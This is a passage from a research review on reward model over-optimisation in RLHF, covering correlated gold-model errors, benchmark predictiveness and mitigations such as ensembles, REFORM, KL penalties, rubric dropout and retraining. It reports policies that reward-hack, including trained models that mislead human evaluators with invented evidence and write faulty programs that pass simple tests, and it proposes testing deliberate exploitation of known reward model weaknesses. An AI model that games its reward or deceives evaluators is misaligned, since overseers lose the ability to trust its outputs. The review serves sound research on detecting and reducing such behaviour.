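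The grid should rank models by their performance on the task, not by parameter count alone. Each run would need to continue well past the peak and track KL distance as well as training steps. Repeating each run several times would show how much of any difference is noise. The reward models should all learn from the same comparisons. A second set of reward models, trained on answers from each policy in turn, would show how much of the gap is due to unfamiliar answers.

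The gold reward has to remain reliable even when the policy is more capable than the reward model. Mathematics and programming suit this well because the experimenter can train a reward model to judge solutions without seeing the answer key or hidden tests, then use the key or tests to determine which solutions were correct. For advice or essays, a reliable gold reward would require human experts with enough time to check the claims.

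Such an experiment could also test step 3 of the argument directly. Once a strong policy has learned to exploit a reward model, one can calculate the probability that a weaker policy would have written the same answers. If that probability is reasonably high, finding the answers did not require greater ability. If it is close to zero, and those answers account for most of the fall in gold reward, the reward model's earlier success against the weaker policy did not show how it would perform against the stronger one.

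To test for deliberate manipulation, a researcher could adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. One copy of a policy would train on documents that accurately describe the reward model's weaknesses, and another on documents that describe weaknesses the reward model does not have. Both would then train against that reward model. If the accurately informed copy peaked much earlier, knowing the reward model's weaknesses would be enough to undo some of the protection. Repeating the test with a larger reward model would show whether size restores it.

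## Whether the tests measure real robustness

Most experiments so far have used another language model to provide the gold reward. If that model makes the same mistakes as the reward model being tested, a policy that exploits those mistakes appears to improve. A large reward model may share more mistakes with the gold model than a small one does.

### Gold models that share the proxy's mistakes

Gao and colleagues built their gold model and proxies from GPT-3 models. Each proxy learned from the gold model's rankings of ordinary answers and had to extrapolate to the unusual answers that a heavily optimised policy writes. Its earlier training on text probably influenced how it extrapolated. The 3-billion-parameter proxy may have extrapolated much as the 6-billion-parameter gold model did, simply because the two started out so similar. It would not have this advantage if human judgements were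 the standard.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of noisy scores, that quality and error each have a variance of 1, so a policy that gains 2 points of proxy reward has gained 1 point of quality. If the gold model shares none of the proxy's error, its score will rise by 1 on average. If it shares three-quarters of the error variance, its score will rise by 1.75. A large proxy that shares errors with the gold model could therefore look much better than a small one that doesn't, even if the two are equally robust.

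Gao and colleagues acknowledged this correlation. One precaution against it is to make the gold model much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, researchers generally do this to mimic human preferences, which are too complex for a network of finite size to capture. The size gap means that every proxy can fail to match the gold model, but the largest proxy is still the closest to it in size.

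*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often separate models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a larger collection of 349 open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size agreed on more of their errors.

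More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different developers. Based on the regression for the 71 models, two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. These models were answering exam questions, not scoring other models' answers, so the evidence about reward models is indirect.

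The obvious control is a gold model from a different family than the proxies. It would have to label a new set of comparisons for training the proxies, because proxies trained on one model's labels would be at a disadvantage if another model judged the results. If large proxies trained on the new labels still resisted over-optimisation better than small ones, a shared architecture could not explain the difference. Aouad and colleagues came close to this design, with gold rewards from an NVIDIA model and proxies from the Qwen3 family, but they were studying the amount of data and fitted each size separately. This control would still be incomplete, because a large, accurate proxy may share more errors with any large gold model than a small proxy does. Human judges, or tasks with known solutions, would be a better check.

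A different problem is that a weak gold model could make an improving policy appear to get worse. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The more accurate models lost marks wherever they were right and the marking model was wrong. A policy that became more accurate than its gold model could lose marks in the same way, and its falling score would look just like the failure that the gap view predicts.

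Averages can also mislead. Most studies compare the average proxy reward with the average gold reward, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that this misses differences between the two on the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. It therefore compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. This helps only if the gold model scores those high-scoring answers accurately.

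### Reward model scores and crowdworkers' ratings

Anthropic's held-out reward models might fail in the same ways as the ones under test, so its comparison with crowdworkers is a more direct check. Bai and colleagues converted the reward model's scores and the crowdworkers' choices into Elo ratings to put them on the same scale. A lead of 1 point in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The reward model still overestimated the assistant's progress when it scored the crowdworkers' own conversations. The team then recalculated the ratings using only which replies the reward model preferred in those conversations, not how far apart their scores were. This made little further difference, so the size of the scores was not the main problem. Because the reward model and the crowdworkers judged the same replies, the remaining overestimate is better evidence of a failure in the reward model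 itself.

Bai and colleagues add that preferences may not add up as Elo ratings assume. Suppose copy B leads copy A by 2 points and copy C leads B by 2, so that people prefer B to A, and C to B, in 88% of comparisons. The formula then gives C a 4-point lead over A, which is about 700 Elo points and means C should win 98% of the time. People might prefer C to A less often than that. If so, the reward model would overestimate progress over a long training run even if it judged every small step correctly.

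The reward model also became less accurate as the replies improved. It predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between replies from the earliest assistants, 70% between replies that an earlier reward model had selected, and 67% between replies from assistants in the later rounds of training. A held-out reward model probably loses accuracy in the same way, so it is least dependable late in training, when over-optimisation is most likely.

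Repeating the crowdworker test on policies trained against smaller reward models would show whether the benefit of size found with the test models also appears in people's judgements. The test would still measure only what crowdworkers prefer, and the reward model was also trained on data from crowdworkers.

### Misread criteria and missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models from different developers instead of a single gold model. Each panel model agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of rubric criteria. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the three scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the difference would be expected if the three models shared some of their mistakes. Disagreement among the experts could also explain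 part of it, since Mahmoud and colleagues report that human graders on similar benchmarks agree with one another about as well as the models agreed with the experts.

A more serious limitation is that the panel applied the same rubrics as the verifier that gave the reward. It could detect when the verifier misread a criterion, but not when the rubric left something out. The team therefore had the three models compare answers again without a rubric, using answers from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained with the stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B.

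The judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without them. They also rated several qualities of the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead.

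Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for mentioning particular facts and one for avoiding false claims, all weighted equally. An answer that mentions four of the facts and makes no false claims scores 5 out of 10, while one that mentions seven and adds three false claims scores 7. Even a verifier that applied every criterion perfectly would reward the second answer more.

A larger verifier may misread fewer criteria, but it cannot add a missing one if it only applies the rubric. The same three models detected the errors when they judged without a rubric, so lack of ability was not the obstacle. A scalar reward model has no written criteria, but its training comparisons can have similar gaps, for example if labellers rarely checked facts.

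The judges without rubrics were also biased. They were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This favours the untrained model, whose answers were much shorter. No human experts compared the two sets of answers, so it is uncertain how much quality declined.

The comparison between verifiers is more dependable. Without rubrics, the judges found that training with the weak verifier lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the strong verifier lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. The stronger verifier therefore did better both with and without rubrics, but training appeared to improve the answers only when they were judged with rubrics.

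The same doubt applies to the HealthBench results, because about 76% of that benchmark's rubric weight also rewards answers for including things. When judges compared answers without rubrics on HealthBench questions, they again preferred the untrained model.

### When people are the gold standard

Human judges do not necessarily solve the problem, because a policy can learn to persuade them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known solutions. In the first, the policy answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

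They used PPO to train policies with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote a few simple tests.

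The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They allowed three minutes per reading answer and ten per program, and paid more for correct judgements. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
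|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training made the policies more convincing but hardly more correct. In the first reading run, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained policies defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

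If these evaluators' approval had been the gold reward, training would have appeared to work in all three runs. A reward model that copied their judgement perfectly would have given credit to about two-thirds of the wrong answers in the reading task. Making a reward model larger can help it copy human judgement more accurately, but does not correct the errors in that judgement.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this problem with a robotic hand trained on human feedback, which learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

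The time limits make the result less general, since three minutes is very little for a passage of that length. People with more time can be reliable, and groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers to the reading questions. The first reading reward model was trained on judgements made without a time limit, yet the policy trained on it still became much better at misleading the evaluators. It is unclear how much of this came from mistakes in those judgements and how much from the reward model's failure to reproduce the judgements accurately.

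Training the same policy against reward models of several sizes could help to separate the reward models' errors in copying human judgements from mistakes in the judgements themselves. If larger reward models raised correctness as well as approval, copying errors would be a large part of the problem. If they raised only approval, the mistakes would more likely lie in the human judgements.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts robustness

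Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers takes much less compute than training a policy against it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on such a benchmark and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap".

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested whether a better benchmark could predict over-optimisation. They took 14 existing reward models used for mathematics and applied best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers, or about 5.9 nats. They fitted OpenAI's best-of-n law to the proxy and gold rewards and defined the degree of over-optimisation as

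γ = area between the proxy and gold curves / area under the gold curve

A γ of zero means the curves coincide. The researchers calculated γ once with gold rewards from a 7-billion-parameter reward model and once with gold rewards from the answer key. They then built 16 benchmarks from the same mathematics problems and measured how much of the variation in γ each one explained. The table shows the results for five of these benchmarks, using gold rewards from the answer key and two policies.

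| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Explained, MetaMATH policy | Explained, Llama 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a human | One by a GPT-4 model without preference training | 3% | 1% |
| The human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One by the same GPT-4 model | 18% | 12% |
| The human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% | 60% |
| The human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 94% | 80% |
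| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% | 84% |

The first row follows the mathematics section of RewardBench, so that section gave almost no information about over-optimisation in this test. Part of the reason is that the correct solutions were written by humans and averaged 219 tokens, while the incorrect ones were machine-written and averaged 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by style alone.

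Benchmarks did better when the two kinds of solution looked alike, when the solutions came from many models, and when each problem had several solutions. Wen and colleagues, who trained reward models on partly flipped labels, likewise recommend spending a fixed budget on more answers per prompt rather than more prompts.

The results were similar whether γ came from the gold reward model or from the answer key. For the MetaMATH policy, the last benchmark in the table explained 88% of the variation when γ came from the gold model and 94% when it came from the answer key. This somewhat supports treating a gold reward model's scores as the truth, but only in mathematics, where the researchers could choose a gold model that was good at finding correct answers.

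One weakness of γ as a measure of robustness is that it can be high even if the gold reward never falls. Suppose the proxy reward is d, the square root of the KL distance, and the gold reward is d(1 − 0.2d). At 5.9 nats, γ is already about 0.48, but the gold reward does not peak until 6.25 nats. γ measures how misleading the proxy has been overall, but not where the gold reward peaks or how steeply it falls.

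Benchmarks that predicted γ well did not always predict policy quality as well. One explained about 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in results after PPO, where another explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also shows that a lead of several points in benchmark accuracy does not guarantee a better policy. Among eight strong reward models that were well matched to the policy, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The correlation between benchmark score and performance was −0.22 for PPO and 0.35 for best-of-n, though neither figure is precise with so few models and such similar PPO results.

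Newer benchmarks are designed to close the gap, with scores checked against trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. Frick et al. (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained policies and had people compare them on a large public platform, then looked for the reward model measures that best predicted those preferences. The resulting benchmark is more useful to a developer who wants people to like the finished model, but it has the same weaknesses as human approval.

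None of this establishes that larger reward models are more robust because they are more accurate. Kim and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger reward models, so their better benchmarks have not yet been used for the comparison that matters most here, which is between several sizes of reward model from one family, trained on the same data and optimised against until well past the peak.

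## Whether cheaper measures can replace size

Even if larger reward models do resist over-optimisation better, they use more compute for every answer they score, so developers will want to know whether something that uses less compute works as well. Alternatives include combining several small reward models and retraining one as the policy changes.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If the models make different mistakes, then when one scores an answer too highly, the others should not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining their scores into one reward: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to their variance.

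Suppose five reward models each score a good answer at 1.8. Four score a padded answer at 1, but the fifth overrates padding and scores that answer at 6.

| Answer | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Padded | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Averaging still favours the padded answer, because one large error outweighs four correct judgements. The other two methods favour the good answer.

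A team from Cambridge and University College London tested ensembles of reward models in 2023 by repeating OpenAI's experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons. The members differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

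In best-of-n experiments with 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward did not decline when the ensemble used its members' lowest score or penalised variance between their scores, but with noisy labels it did decline when the ensemble averaged them. Under PPO, the lowest-score and variance-penalised methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

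The team also tried reward models with 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Ensembles still helped at 1.3 billion, nearly the size of the policy, and their benefit added to the benefit of size, which is an argument for using both. Running five members takes about as much compute per answer as running one model five times larger. Ensembles save compute mainly in pretraining, because all five members can start from the same small language model.

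That shared starting point was a weakness. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained each version as a reward model five times. These reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

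In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used 3B reward models for best-of-n selection, then used a larger T5 reward model to compare the selected summaries with the starting policy's.

| Reward model | Summaries judged better than the starting policy's |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

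Separate pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble, but it requires five pretraining runs. It also did not make up for very small members. Under reinforcement learning, policies trained with these more varied ensembles eventually scored lower on the larger T5 model, but only when the members had 220 million parameters. Evaluation with Google's PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the T5 model. This suggests that the T5 model's scores were too high, since it was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles.

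Ensembles cannot correct errors that all their members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these patterns, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The researchers suggest that members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on outputs far from their training data, which a heavily optimised policy produces.

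Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate language models tend to have more of their wrong answers in common. If reward models do the same, an ensemble will add less protection against over-optimisation as its members get larger and more accurate.

### Training the reward model differently

Ensembles also have a problem that suggested a remedy for single reward models. Training uses only the differences between scores, so each member can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. The lowest score in an ensemble may then come from the member with the lowest constant. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

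Hong and colleagues, who blame over-optimisation on widely dispersed hidden states, use a similar penalty for a single reward model. Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, applies it to a whole batch of comparisons:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

If the scores in a batch average 2 and λ is 0.001, the penalty adds 0.004 to the loss. The formula restrains only the average score, although the researchers describe it as a restraint on extreme scores. Scores of 10 and −10, for example, average zero and incur no penalty. The penalty still made the lengths of the hidden states vary much less in the two 3B models for which the researchers show these results.

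The tests of the method used Llama and Qwen reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A 1.5B policy trained against a 3B reward model kept gaining gold reward when the penalty was applied, but its gold reward levelled off halfway through training without it. An 8B reward model was then trained with different values of λ and tested on RM-Bench, where the hard pairs differ only subtly.

| λ | Accuracy on hard pairs | Accuracy on easy pairs | Overall |
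|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 47.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty therefore raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, without improving the total. This may still be worthwhile, because in the benchmark's paper, accuracy on hard pairs was the best predictor of how good the trained policy would be, while accuracy on easy pairs predicted almost nothing.

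With λ at 0.001, a policy trained against the 8B reward model wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained against the ordinary version. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose only from 8.4% to 9.0%. The effect on length is more interesting, because NVIDIA's team had controlled length by replacing a 7B reward model with a 72B one, while this change to the training formula added no cost per answer. But the penalty helped larger reward models more, so a developer who chose a small one to save money would gain least from it.

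A reward model can also learn from examples of its own mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) propose a method for this, called REFORM, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*.

1. Train a reward model, then select the 5% of training comparisons that it predicts most confidently.
2. For each one, write a new good answer that the reward model underrates. A policy trained on the preferences proposes likely next words, and the search picks those that lower the score.
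3. Write a new bad answer that the reward model overrates. This time the policy has learned from reversed preferences, and the search picks words that raise the score.
4. Keep the new answers that the reward model ranks wrongly against the original ones, label them correctly, and train a new reward model on the enlarged dataset.

This added 10% to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang tested 7B and 14B reward models on answers altered by padding, repetition, misspelling or capital letters. On average, REFORM reduced the loss of accuracy from these changes, although it did slightly worse on capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test comparisons, so these drops amount to three and nine comparisons and could easily be chance.

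Pathmanathan and Huang also trained policies against the improved reward model, and a Gemini model judged their answers slightly less harmful than before. This is only weak evidence about over-optimisation, because they used best-of-16, which gives a KL divergence of less than 2 nats, and stopped the PPO runs early. Neither method optimised far enough to show how the gold reward would eventually decline. The 7B and 14B models also came from different families, so the experiment cannot show whether REFORM makes up for a difference in size.

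A simpler approach is to train the reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that this made a reward model less sensitive to other kinds of rewording too, and that aligning a policy with that model gave better outputs. The exception was safety questions, which the training data did not explicitly cover.

### Holding the policy back

A developer can also limit how far the policy moves without changing the reward model. Early stopping means ending training before the gold reward falls, or going back to a copy of the policy saved before it fell. A KL penalty has much the same effect, because moving further eventually adds more to the penalty than to the reward.

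A short calculation shows why the two are so alike. Gao and colleagues found that at large distances the proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL distance. Suppose the proxy reward equals d and the penalty is c·d². The penalised reward, d − c·d², is then highest at d = 1/(2c), so training settles there. The table uses the illustrative law from earlier with a = 1 and b = 0.4, which puts the peak gold reward at 20 nats.

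| Penalty coefficient c | KL distance where training settles (nats) | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 0.11 | 21 | 1.79 |
| 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.58 |

Choosing c therefore amounts to choosing where to stop optimising. The best value of c only reaches the peak gold reward, 1.79. In the same example, a larger reward model that lowered b to 0.35 would raise the peak to 2.24. Gao and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty also behaved much like runs stopped early.

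PPO also has a built-in limit that keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues noticed that this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

It is hard to know where to stop, because the proxy reward doesn't show where the gold reward peaks. Aouad and colleagues proved a limit on how much KL distance can be useful with a given number of comparisons, but the peak may come well before that limit. A developer who stops too early loses some of the improvement. In the ensemble experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. With the conservative ensemble scores, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the gold reward.

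### Changing the rubric at every step

When a judge applies the same rubric throughout training, the policy can learn shortcuts that satisfy it. For example, it may open every answer with a tidy list because many rubrics reward good organisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly remove some of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick earns credit every time. The judge uses the same shortened rubric for all answers to a prompt, which keeps their scores comparable. The method works rather like an ensemble of many rubrics, but needs no extra calls to the judge.

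The team trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the full rubrics to grade the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks, and those grades were the gold reward. The late averages in the table cover steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and policy | Peak, no dropout | Peak, about 50% dropped | Late average, no dropout | Late average, about 30% dropped | Late average, about 50% dropped |
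|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak gold reward but usually reduced the later decline. In the 8B science runs, the gold reward peaked near step 200 with or without dropout. By step 600 it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout removed about half the criteria. The benefit lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two passes through the data, so dropout did more than postpone the decline. But they ran each setting only once, and the better dropout rate varied between subjects and policy sizes.

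Removing too many criteria also did harm, as dropping about 60% of them in the 8B medical runs gave a slightly lower late average than dropping none. Near-duplicate criteria also make dropout less effective. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight, so the policy usually still gets credit for the same trick. The team therefore removed similar criteria together, which improved the gold reward further.

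Stopping early would have worked better than dropout in these runs. The ordinary 8B science policy scored 67.5 at its peak, ten points above the late average with dropout. Finding that peak requires a reliable judge, though, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training answer. Unlike dropout, which mostly did not raise the peak, a stronger judge in training can do so, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a stronger verifier in their medical runs.

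### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

As the policy improves, its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. Retraining the reward model on comparisons between the policy's current answers corrects this mismatch. It also gives labellers a chance to mark down any trick the policy has just learned.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their law for reinforcement learning. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Adding up the k rounds gives

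R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so the gain from retraining is b·d·log k. With b = 0.4, d = 4 and k = 4, it is 0.4 × 4 × 1.39, or about 2.2. If a = 1, the gold reward rises from 1.8 with one reward model to 4.0 with four. By comparison, a larger reward model that lowered b from 0.40 to 0.35 would add less than 0.3 at the same distance.

The estimate makes two doubtful assumptions, that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. A later reward model has to compare better and more similar answers, which Anthropic's reward models did less accurately, so its a might be lower or its b higher. The formula also predicts that gains grow without limit as rounds are added. With 100 rounds in the same example, the gold reward would be about 9.2. This is because the law is wrong at very short distances, and Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to fail when the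 rounds become too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studied repeated retraining. Over-optimisation became milder from round to round, but the gains shrank, which does not fit constant coefficients. Policies that had over-optimised in an early round often failed to recover later unless training restarted from the original policy, so retraining works best before much over-optimisation has occurred.

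Even on the optimistic estimate, retraining does not remove the losses captured by *a*, including those from random noise in the scores. It also repeats any mistake labellers make consistently. The main expense is collecting new comparisons for each round, but that expense does not grow with the number of answers the reward model scores.

### Letting the judge reason first

A generative judge that reasons before its verdict uses more compute without more parameters, but the evidence that this can substitute for size is mixed. In the story-writing experiments, judges that reasoned were more accurate than those that didn't, but the policies trained against them were usually worse. GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons first, applied rubrics almost as accurately as the 120B version, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy against it. A small judge that writes a long explanation can also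 use more compute than a larger one that gives a short answer.

### What each measure costs and leaves undone

Most of these measures work alongside a larger reward model and do not provide all of its benefits. Retraining is probably the closest substitute because it deals directly with unfamiliar answers, but it requires more labelling instead of more computation.

| Measure | Extra cost | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves |
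|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | More compute for every answer scored | Misjudgements of unfamiliar answers | Mistakes in the labels |
| Ensemble | Several scores per answer, and several pretraining runs for the best version | Mistakes peculiar to one member | Mistakes that all members share |
| Sum-to-zero regularisation | Almost none | Mistakes on subtle comparisons, and excessive length | Mistakes in the labels, with more errors on easy comparisons |
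| REFORM | A search for mistakes and a second training run | Weaknesses that the search finds | Weaknesses that it misses |
| KL penalty or early stopping | The starting policy's probabilities for each answer, or occasional gold scores | None, but it limits the damage they do | All the reward model's errors |
| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | Tricks that satisfy a few recurring criteria | Criteria missing from the rubric, and most of the judge's misreadings |
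| Retraining | New comparisons for each round | Misjudgements of answers the policy has begun to write | Random noise and consistent labelling mistakes |
| Reasoning before the verdict | More text for every judgement | Some wrong verdicts on fixed pairs | Weaknesses that appear only under optimisation |
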